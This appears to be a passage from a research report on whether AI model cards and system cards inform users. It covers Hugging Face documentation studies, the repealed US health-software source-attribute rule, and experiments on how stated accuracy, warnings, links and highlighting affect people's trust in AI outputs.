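Toma and colleagues also checked what each card contained before the user posted their question. In 22 cases, about 5% of the questions, the answer was already there, though sometimes only in the model's tags or on the card for its base model. Those users either hadn't read the card or hadn't found the answer in it. These cases are some of the only direct evidence of people missing information that a developer had published.

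When a model card leaves out something a user needs, the user may have to ask for it and may not get a reply. Half of the questions that received a reply got one on the same day or soon after, but 28.8% of all questions were still open with no reply. The study's abstract gives 40.1% because it counts only the open questions. Discussions were much more likely to be closed if someone from the model's team took part, presumably because other people often don't know the answer.

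None of these studies measured how often the public opens a system card, how far they read, or whether it affects what they do. Some experts do read the cards, since AI researchers spotted the hidden safeguard in the Fable 5 card within hours. But that doesn't show whether a tenant asking a chatbot for advice would read one. OpenAI and Anthropic could count visits to their cards, which would at least put an upper limit on the number of readers.

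### Do better cards make models more popular?

Models with good cards are more popular, as they might be if people consulted cards when choosing, but it's hard to say why. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least downloaded 80%. The popular models' cards had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the others. But the two groups overlapped a good deal. If you picked one model at random from each, the popular one would have the longer card roughly 65% of the time.

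Popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers and to code on GitHub. Whether developers had entered test results in the model's structured data made a negligible difference to popularity. Many developers give results only in the text of the card, so results may still matter. But the pattern would make sense if people mostly used cards to get a model running, as Toma and colleagues' questions suggest.

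In an earlier review, *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gathered 12 claims from 18 papers about how people reuse models. One claim, based on surveys and a case study, was that the quality of documentation affects which model people choose. To test it, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether each model's card contained five standard sections. The 1,000 most popular models scored much higher than the 1,000 least popular. Jones and colleagues took this correlation as confirmation that documentation matters in choosing a model, which is a stronger claim than the correlation supports.

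Popularity could just as well lead to good model cards. A developer whose model has a million users has more reason to write a good card, and more people asking for one. A large company may also have both a famous name that attracts users and staff to write documentation. In interviews covered by the review, engineers said that popularity influenced their choice more than quality or maintenance did. If so, a model can become popular for reasons other than its card, attract more users because it is popular, and get a good card along the way.

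### The download experiment

Separating these explanations requires adding cards to models and seeing what happens, which Liang and colleagues did in November 2022. They picked 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. All were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model, averaging about 600 words. They published 26 cards in one week and the other 16 in the next.

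For comparison, they randomly selected 92 models that met the same conditions and left them alone. They then compared each model's weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. They divided each model's figures by its own earlier average, so that a few very popular models wouldn't dominate the result. The estimated effect of a card is

(change in downloads with a new card) − (change in downloads without one)

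The subtraction removes anything that affected all the models alike, such as growth in the site's traffic.

| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (95% interval −1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (95% interval +10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

Downloads rose by about 12% on average across all 42 models. The cards apparently had a large effect on the 16 models in the second batch, which accounted for nearly all of the increase, and no effect on the first batch. With so few models, a handful that happened to become popular could explain much of the increase.

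Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, since people download fewer models then. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both batches, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. Liang and colleagues also mention the small sample, which seems a better explanation, and call for larger randomised studies. The experiment is modest evidence that a card can increase downloads, but gives no evidence of a reliable effect.

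Even a large, reliable increase in downloads wouldn't show that cards help people judge a model, because downloading a model doesn't mean deciding to trust it with a task. Some downloads happen automatically whenever a program needs the model. An engineer who tries three models and rejects two has downloaded all three. Download counts also leave out people who read a card, learn that the model can't do the job and don't download it, even though the card helped them.

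A good card could reduce downloads. Suppose that 100 people visit a model's page, and the model would suit 50 of them. Without a card, 60 people download it, including 30 of those it suits. With a card that explains its limits, 45 of the people it suits download it, and only 5 of the others. Downloads fall from 60 to 50, but the number of people who make the right choice, including those who rightly don't download it, rises from 50 to 90. A card that hid the model's weaknesses might increase downloads while leading fewer people to the right choice, and it would look like a success if judged by downloads.

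Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust would also require some model cards that report poor results, and a way to check whether people whose tasks didn't suit those models then avoided using them.

### The call for evidence

Winecoff and Bogen describe an earlier experiment that came closer to testing people's judgement, though it concerned documentation of data rather than models. Each of 23 practitioners received a dataset and a scenario for using it, and some also received a document about the data. Those with the document were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting. The others often recognised the problems once the researcher pressed them. Both groups struggled to plan what to do about the problems they noticed.

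Such tests were rare. Winecoff and Bogen examined 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and found that only eight came with any empirical evidence to guide their design or show how well they worked. Most inventors of a format tested it by filling it in themselves. This shows that a motivated expert can complete the form, but not that a busy engineer would, or that anybody would benefit from reading it. Winecoff and Bogen called the evidence that documentation improves how organisations govern AI "limited", and argued in a companion piece that best practices should rest on evidence from practice.

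Toma, Sadeghi, Wu and their colleagues have since added much to what is known about what users ask, how researchers choose models and which cards accompany popular models, but none of them gave a report to some people and withheld it from others. In health care, US rules made software suppliers offer clinicians this kind of information. Elsewhere, the more visible activity has been in writing standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun drafting a standard for documenting datasets and models. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center welcomed the effort but asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems and on putting the standard into practice.

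Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* recommends plain-language examples, and testing the draft with organisations outside the technology industry to check that they can use it. The housing charity would be a good place to start. NIST, or whoever runs the trials, should ask the manager to make an actual decision using the document. A manager who only says that it looks useful would tell them little more than Hugging Face's eight respondents did in 2022.

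## What happened when US health software had to supply model cards?

In January 2025, a US federal rule began to require suppliers of health record software to provide something very similar to a model card with each of their predictive tools. Almost every American hospital uses such software, so the rule could have been a large test of whether people consult model reports. But the government decided to repeal the requirement, which ends on 28 December 2026. When it made that decision, there were no public figures on how often people had opened the cards.

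### What the rule required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Participation is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to join some Medicare programmes. According to the law firm Mintz's summary, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software. In its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) added conditions for software that helps clinicians make decisions.

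According to *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), the rule defines a predictive tool as any technology that learns relationships from training data and supports decisions with a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A language model that recommends treatments would probably fit this definition. But ONC and its critics mostly discussed risk scores, such as an alert that a patient may have sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A risk score does only one job, so what happened to its card is only indirect evidence about system cards.

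Developers had to offer 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied. The table groups the main ones, using descriptions from Nonalgorithmic's blog post about the repeal, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), and HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The example questions are ones a hospital might ask about a sepsis alert.

| Source attributes | Question about a sepsis alert |
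|---|---|
| Developer and source of funding | Does whoever paid for it gain if doctors order more tests? |
| Output, intended use and uses out of scope | Does a high score mean sepsis now, or a risk of it later? |
| Intended patients | Is it meant for children? |
| Training data, and use of demographic data | Did it learn from patients like ours? Does it use race? |
| Validation and performance | How many cases does it miss? |
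| Known risks and limits | When should staff be wary of the score? |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Will the developer notice if it gets worse? |

Clinicians might not have seen any of this beside the alert. The descriptions had to be in plain language, but according to HIMSS, a health technology association, the software could show them on screen, behind a click or through a link. Developers could also mark certain attributes as unavailable. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI* adds that the software had to let "a limited set of identified users" record, change and access the attributes. If a hospital gave that access only to its IT staff, few doctors would have opened an attribute.

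ONC expected much of the benefit to come from hospitals choosing more accurate tools. It estimated that wider use of more sensitive sepsis models, which miss fewer cases, could save up to $3 billion over ten years. For this to work, someone at the hospital has to compare two sepsis models and pick the better one, but nobody has to read anything at the bedside.

### The proposal to repeal it

On 29 December 2025, ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, proposed removing both the source attributes and a requirement that developers manage their tools' risks. The rule had been in force for just under a year. Politics was part of the reason. In HTI-1, the office had cited two executive orders, on racial equity and on safe AI, which the new president revoked in January 2025. A later order required agencies to review what they had done under the AI order.

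The office also gave practical reasons. Developers had said that the rule was expensive and held back innovation, and that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to engage with source attributes. The office knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, or that the rule had led a hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to expect the information to help hospitals and professionals decide which tools to use.

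Clinicians may well have been too busy to read the attributes. At ten seconds each, 31 attributes would take about five minutes to read, and a nurse who receives a sepsis alert should spend those five minutes with the patient. The nurse also can't learn from the attributes whether that particular alert is a false alarm.

Still, the office had little evidence for its claim about clinicians. It relied on a letter that the developers' trade association sent in April 2025, less than four months after the requirement began. The association's members had to pay for compliance, and the letter was a set of suggestions for deregulation.

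We can learn even less from the lack of public evidence. Hospitals don't normally publish records of what their staff click on, so there might well be no public evidence even if people had opened the attributes every day. Developers could probably have supplied some evidence. Elsewhere in the same proposal, ASTP/ONC cites developers' figures for a feature that merges outside records into a patient's file. Epic's customers had used it to reconcile 66 million medications, and clinicians using Oracle Health's software were adding about 491,000 outside medications a month and rejecting 2.69 million. If these companies can count rejected medications, they can presumably count how often someone opens a source attribute. ASTP/ONC could have asked for those counts before proposing repeal.

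It's also unsurprising that the office found no published research showing that the rule had helped. Hospitals don't often choose a new sepsis model, so researchers could hardly have measured an improvement in those choices and published the result within a year.

The developers argued more convincingly that the rule treated companies unequally. It applied to companies that sold certified software but not to many other technology companies with similar products. A hospital comparing two sepsis tools might therefore get 31 attributes for one and only marketing material for the other. Extending the requirement to all companies would also have solved this, but the office said its legal authority was limited.

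### California's reply

The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the repeal in a letter to the federal government on 27 February. Rob Bonta, the state's Attorney General, had begun an inquiry in August 2022 into how health care providers dealt with racial and ethnic disparities when they used commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' own assessments that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, often because the vendors treated this information as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but didn't report checking whether bias remained.

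One of Bonta's examples shows how a source attribute could help. In 2019, researchers found that a widely used program for selecting patients for intensive support was far less likely to pick Black patients. The program used the cost of people's care as a stand-in for their medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care tended to cost less than that of equally sick white patients. Removing race from the data wouldn't have solved this. Hospital staff who read that the program predicted cost could have spotted the problem, but only if they had asked whether cost was a good measure of need.

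In another of the letter's cases, the University of California San Francisco reported bias in a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book those slots. Poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. A description of the output would probably not have alerted a hospital to this danger, because predicting missed appointments sounds harmless. The hospital would have needed separate results for different groups of patients.

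These are good reasons for hospitals to want the information, but they don't show that anyone used it. Bonta wrote that the inquiry's findings contradicted the federal claims about clinicians, because providers had said that clear information from vendors was important. But a hospital can want better information and never click on the link. The inquiry also began more than two years before developers had to supply source attributes, so some of the hospitals' complaints may predate that requirement.

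Bonta argued that if some providers found the cards hard to use, that called for "revisiting, rather than retreating from" the requirement. His argument is convincing if the cards were too long, vague or technical, since the government could have asked for shorter and clearer ones. It's less convincing if clinicians on a ward were the wrong readers, because rewording a description of the training data won't give a nurse a reason to read it during a shift.

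Bonta also noted that inadequate or misleading cards would be hard for anyone to use. In 2024, Texas settled with a health care AI company that, according to the letter, had made false claims about its products. Companies required to disclose test results could still report false ones, so a hospital would need some way to check the results.

The letter's best argument is that source attributes help health care providers comply with Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar factors as inputs. A compliance officer could look this up once for each tool in its source attributes. Without the attributes, the officer has to get the answer from the vendor some other way.

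### The Coalition for Health AI

Bonta also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies that promotes its own model card. In March 2025, the coalition collected more than 150 responses from its members, and about 90% rated transparency in AI as important. Support was particularly high for disclosing a model's limitations and risks and for testing the model for bias in real use.

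This is weak evidence about hospitals because the respondents included technology companies, academics and professional services firms, and all belonged to an organisation that promotes responsible AI in health care. It is also easy to say that transparency is important and, as with Hugging Face's survey, the answers don't show what the respondents had read.

The coalition also introduced its cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. This is better evidence of demand than survey answers. But Bonta doesn't say what staff there did with the cards. It would help to know whether a committee had ever rejected a tool, or limited its use, because of something on a card.

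### Clinicians or committees?

The two sides partly had different readers in mind. In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University had proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label that would give clinicians a tool's uses, performance and warnings, and illustrated it with a sepsis model. Their paper proposed a format and doesn't show whether clinicians made better decisions with the label. Still, a single page of directions and warnings seems to suit a clinician in a hurry, while the 31 source attributes seem to suit a committee deciding whether the hospital should use a tool at all.

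The number of times a card is opened can understate its effect, because a committee might read it only once and use it to decide where a tool is used. For example, a hospital might plan to turn on a sepsis tool that will produce 20,000 alerts a year. Before it does, the six members of a committee each open the source attributes, learn that the developer tested the tool only on adults, and decide to keep it off the children's wards. If no clinician ever opens the attributes, the software would log only six openings for 20,000 alerts, and the card would wrongly appear to have had little effect on care.

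Some hospitals may have used the attributes in this way. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, from a handbook on governing AI in academic medical centres, lists them as a required item when a centre considers a clinical AI tool. It also says the rule led several major centres to adopt the model card format. But a checklist shows what its author thinks committees should do, and a busy committee could file the document without reading it.

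ASTP/ONC mentioned administrators when it said it had no evidence that anyone had opened an attribute, but its argument about time and technical background was about clinicians treating patients. To find out whether committees benefited, someone would have had to look at which tools hospitals rejected or restricted, and why.

### The final rule

ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, the final rule removed only 14, revised seven and left the other 39 unchanged. One of the revisions removed all the source attributes and the risk management requirement.

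ONC's reasons had changed little. As Nonalgorithmic summarises them, clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms should be left to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. ONC acknowledged that transparency had value but went ahead with the removal.

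The number of objections doesn't show how many hospitals used the cards, but the point about readers deserved more weight. ONC originally expected the rule to lead hospitals to choose better tools, so looking at what clinicians did during care wasn't enough to judge the rule.

The developers' trade association, the EHR Association (2026), was "pleased" that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations, though its short statement doesn't mention model cards. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. That estimate covers all the changes in the rule, so it doesn't show how much developers will save by no longer supplying source attributes.

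The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, says the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that follow on 1 January 2027. According to Nonalgorithmic, the source attributes and the risk management requirement both end on 28 December. This fits the *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, in which ONC scheduled the change to decision support for the day the final rule took effect.

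Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so the rule against discrimination will then be their only federal safeguard. That rule puts the duty on hospitals, which will have to ask vendors for information that the vendors no longer have to supply.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever a vendor updates a model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

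It also advises hospitals to record how often their staff overrule a tool, and gives an example from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong about these, since it may have been designed to leave doubtful cases to people. But a hospital that kept such a record would know how often its staff disagreed with a tool, which it couldn't learn from a developer's card.

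## Does reading about a model's accuracy and limits make trust more accurate?

A hospital that records how often its staff overrule a tool learns how much they rely on it. To learn whether they overrule it at the right times, the hospital also has to find out which of the tool's outputs were right. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that they reject.

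Suppose a model drafts 100 letters for a caseworker at the housing charity, and 80 are correct while 20 contain a mistake. The table uses invented figures to show what the caseworker might do after reading different things about the model. A good decision means accepting a correct draft or rejecting one that contains a mistake.

| What the caseworker read | Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Good decisions |
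|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 25% | 25% | 75 |
| A report full of high scores | 68 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 15% | 75% | 73 |
| A report on where the model fails | 64 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 20% | 5% | 83 |

After reading the high scores, the caseworker accepts 83 drafts instead of 65 and would probably report trusting the model more. But the number of good decisions falls slightly, and three times as many faulty letters go out to tenants. Only the other report helps the caseworker, who still accepts 65 drafts after reading it, the same number as with no report. An experiment that only counted acceptances would therefore show no effect from that report.

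A caseworker who has already worked out the right deadline isn't relying on the model by agreeing with it. Some experimenters therefore ask participants for their own answer before showing them the model's.

Most of the experiments below measure how much people say they trust a model or how often they follow it. They can show that a piece of information raised or lowered trust, but usually not whether people then accepted the right outputs.

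### Stated accuracy and what people see for themselves

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes an experiment in which 1,994 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. For each of 40 cases, participants read about the pair, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some participants read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases, and saw this figure again beside every prediction. Halfway through, all participants saw their own accuracy on the first 20 cases and the model's, which was always 80%.

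The stated figures were true because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They picked 40 cases on which all four models made the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the stated figure.

Before they received feedback halfway through, participants who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the others did. Those who had read 60% or 70% followed it about as much as those given no figure. On one measure, how often participants switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it, the stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation before the feedback and 1.4% afterwards. Offering ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

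Every group followed the model more after the feedback, even the people who had read that its accuracy was 95% and had just learned that it scored 80%. They may have been comparing the model with themselves, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants did as well as it did. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to try a task themselves before they use a model, so that they know how good they are at it.

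Two further experiments varied how well the model did in the first half. In the first, with 757 new participants, people still followed the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60% if it had just scored 100%, but not if it had just scored 55%. In the second, with another 1,042 participants, people who had seen the model do better followed it more in the second half, whatever its stated accuracy. Here the stated accuracy still mattered after a score of 55%, perhaps because the two stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%. Seeing a model do badly at first therefore weakens the effect of a published accuracy figure but doesn't always cancel it.

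Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave the same task to 1,224 people and showed a confidence score with each prediction, which was the model's estimate of its chance of being right. They varied the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%), its score in the first half (55% or 95%), and its confidence (low or high). The table shows the effect of raising each one, measured in the second half, when every group saw the same yes/no predictions. Effects are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals.

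| Measure of trust | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions were right | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.15 | 0.35 | No clear effect |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.19 | 0.75 | No clear effect |
| Trust that people reported at the end | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 | No clear effect |

The accuracy people observed affected switching about four times as much as the stated accuracy they read. The observed scores differed by 40 percentage points and the stated ones by only 30, but observed accuracy still had about three times the effect per point. The confidence scores changed what people believed about the predictions but had no clear effect on whether they followed them.

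It is harder to judge whether the extra trust was better placed, because neither paper gives separate figures for how often participants followed right and wrong predictions. In the second half, the model was right 80% of the time, while Rechkemmer and Yin's participants were right 62.8% of the time by themselves. When two parties disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be right, so the more accurate party is right in most of the disagreements. Participants would therefore usually have improved their accuracy by switching to the model's answer more often.

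The first half was different for participants whose model scored 55%, hardly better than the 53.6% they scored unaided. Yet those who had read that its accuracy was 90% switched to its answers 5.5 percentage points more often than those who had read 60%. Participants had no way of knowing that the model would help so little on these cases, and it was reasonable to give weight to a large earlier test. A reader of a model card can likewise rely too much on a model by assuming that its test score will hold for a new kind of letter.

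Participants may also have put too much weight on their own experience. A model that is right 80% of the time will get 14 or fewer of 20 cases right about one time in five, and someone who saw such a run would trust the model too little.

### Telling people about a weakness

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether it helps to warn people about a model's limitations. They recruited 418 members of the public in the UK and showed each person 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph came with a model's score for the likelihood of melanoma (a skin cancer), a score for how reliable that prediction was, and an image marking the areas that most influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction from 0 to 100 and estimated its accuracy.

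The researchers gave five groups different introductions. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw two examples each: two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

The group that received the warning gave the highest average trust rating, about 73, compared with 67 for the group that saw no examples and 70 or 71 for the other three groups. The warned group also estimated the model's accuracy about six points higher than the group without examples did.

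The warning had no clear effect on trust in either direction. The warned group had also seen two examples, so its result doesn't show that warnings increase trust. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of example but no warning, and the difference between those groups was small enough to be due to chance. The warned participants had understood the warning at least to some extent, since they scored higher than the others on a check of whether people had taken in its message.

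Ventura and colleagues also measured the gap between each person's ratings and the model's actual performance on the cases that person saw. They conclude that disclosing limitations affected this gap, but the result was inconsistent. The gap for trust differed between the warned group and the group without examples on three of the six performance measures, and the gap for estimated accuracy differed on four. The set of 15 photographs a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the trust gap, and the introduction explained about another 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that people's experience with a model matters more than what they read beforehand. But part of the effect of the photographs comes from the measure itself, because the model's actual performance also differed between the sets.

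In every group, average trust was close to the average accuracy of the predictions people saw. People can achieve this match without being able to tell good predictions from bad ones, for example by rating every prediction at 70 when the model is right 70% of the time. A patient, though, needs to know whether to believe the prediction about their own mole. Participants never had to decide whether to accept a prediction, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have changed their over-reliance or under-reliance.

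The warning may have done so little partly because participants couldn't act on it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes that descriptions of a model's behaviour should be actionable, simple and significant. They should help users decide whether to rely on the model and how to override it, be simple enough to remember, and cover behaviour that is common or has serious consequences. The skin model's sensitivity to small changes may be significant, but the warning wasn't actionable because participants couldn't rotate a photograph and see whether the prediction changed.

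The warning "The model often misreads dates on scanned pages" meets all three principles. At the property firm, the model gets 128 dates wrong in 1,000 contracts, and 120 of those are on scans. A clerk who accepts every date has an over-reliance of 100%. A clerk who knows about the problem with scans and checks all of them accepts only 8 of the 128 wrong dates, an over-reliance of about 6%. This clerk also checks 480 correct dates, or 55% of all the correct ones, because the warning doesn't identify which dates on the scans are wrong. Even so, checking only the scans is the firm's cheapest policy.

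### Do these results apply to language models?

The speed-dating and skin experiments used classifiers, models that choose between two answers. Some of the findings probably apply to language models too. People will surely keep giving weight to their own experience, and they have much more of it with chatbots than Yin and colleagues' participants had with a dating model. The effect sizes are much less likely to be the same.

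Participants in the experiments read one accuracy percentage for the exact task they were doing, and saw it again with every decision. A system card has dozens of scores on other tasks, and a caseworker who once read it won't have it in view while checking a letter. Stated accuracy would probably have less effect in ordinary use, except where a company repeats one impressive number in its advertising.

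The feedback was also unrealistic. The speed-dating participants learned the model's true score halfway through, but a caseworker may never learn that a letter gave the wrong deadline, because the tenant may not notice or may not complain. If nobody reports the errors, a model that is right 80% of the time can appear to be right almost every time. People who trust their own experience over a published figure would then be relying on worse evidence.

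People's trust didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases, although Ventura and colleagues had expected it to. This isn't surprising, since participants never saw the correct diagnoses. Most users of language models similarly don't learn the correct answers to questions they can't check themselves.

The output of a language model is also harder to accept or reject as a whole. A caseworker might keep three paragraphs of a draft letter, rewrite the fourth and miss an error in the second. To measure over-reliance in such cases, a researcher would have to count the errors left in the final letter, not the drafts that people use.

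### Labels, links and highlighted text

Some designers have tried to make model information easier to take in by reducing it to a label. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, mostly developers and other technical staff, about labels resembling the European Union's energy labels for appliances. The labels compared image classifiers on the quality of their predictions and how much energy and computing power they used.

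Many interviewees liked the labels. One thought the main advantage was being able "to land on a decision immediately". Another found the label consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". The interviewees' trust depended mostly on how usable the label was and whether they believed its issuer. They disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to certify their own models.

Interviews like these can show that people like a label, but not that it leads to better decisions, since a quick decision may be a careless one. The experimental evidence that Fischer and colleagues cite is mixed even on whether labels raise trust, with one study finding an increase and another finding none. A label that raised trust equally in good and bad models would make people's judgement of the bad ones worse. To test whether labels make trust more accurate, researchers would have to put accurate labels on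 models of different quality and see whether people trust the better models more.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied language models directly. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI search had written to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score, and also asked how willing participants were to share the answer with a friend.

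The groups saw the same text with different additions. The table compares three of these groups with one that saw the AI's answers with no additions.

| Addition | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting of doubtful statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| A short account of how the system works, with its pros and cons | −0.01 (no clear effect) | +0.01 (no clear effect) |

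Links raised trust by about the same amount whether or not they were all genuine. In seven of the nine answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken, irrelevant or invented one for some participants, which made no detectable difference to their ratings. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, the extra trust was largely unwarranted, because it didn't respond to the quality of the evidence. But the answers were the same in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show that the bad links led people to accept more false statements. Adding links also raised trust only slightly, by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

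A model report contains many similar signs of rigour, such as citations, confidence intervals and the names of outside testers. If readers respond to these without checking them, as people did with the links, a careless report could gain about as much trust as a careful one. Li and Aral's participants were members of the public rating a short answer. An engineer choosing a model might check more carefully, but couldn't check every reference in a 300-page system card.

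The researchers tested two versions of highlighting and randomly chose one for each answer a participant saw. One version marked statements in orange if other web pages contradicted or didn't support them. The other also marked well-supported statements in green. Trust fell with both versions, though less with the one that included green. This result seems discouraging for anyone who wants companies to be honest about uncertainty.

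However, lower trust may have been the right response. The researchers marked claims in orange when they had found conflicting evidence online, so readers had reason to trust those answers less. Participants also rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings can't distinguish readers who used the colours well, believing some sentences and doubting others, from readers who just trusted everything less.

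Of the three additions, the account of pros and cons is the most like a model report. People who saw it read that Google had designed the system to support its answers with good web pages, which reduced made-up facts, but that the system could still misread those pages, get facts wrong or show bias. The pros took up a long paragraph and the cons a single sentence. On average, the account had no clear effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. They probably had the least experience to compare with what they read, so the choice of what to put in a short introduction may matter more for them than for others.

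None of the experiments described here gave people a whole model card or system card. A longer report might have a larger effect than Google's few paragraphs because it contains more evidence, or a smaller one because people stop reading.

### From one right answer to the next

Nobody can test a language model on everything, so people guess how it will perform from what they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these guesses. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks.

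For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimates of how it would do on the other. An answer about a television comedy, for example, doesn't change what people expect of the model's arithmetic. When people did revise their estimates, the changes were fairly predictable. A small language model that the researchers trained on the survey could predict whether people would change their minds, with an AUROC of 0.81 (guessing scores 0.5). It also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's minds more often than a right one.

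People's expectations would be reasonable for a person, but a language model can succeed at one task and fail at an easier or very similar one. Someone who can apply an economic formula can usually do basic arithmetic. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out how much of an increase in income people would spend, but got a simple calculation with small whole numbers wrong. It also kept track of which footballer was playing in which position in one question, but failed on another that was almost identical.

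A more capable model can lead to worse results if users misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced calculus problem may assume it can do all three. If the user gives it equal numbers of each kind of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong. A user who recognizes that the first model can only do arithmetic will give it only arithmetic problems and get no wrong answers.

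To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's likely expectations with the actual answers of eight models. They scored each expectation as

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it's wrong, and *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that it's right. The expectation scores well if *b* is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The number α is how many times worse it is to use a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. Someone with a given α should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). If both mistakes are equally bad, that threshold is 50%, and if a wrong answer is 99 times worse, it is 99%. The researchers then scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the models.

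| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 did best of the eight models when both mistakes were equally bad, but worst when a wrong answer was 99 times worse than the other mistake. Alpaca, a much weaker model, did best in that case. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence in high-stakes uses.

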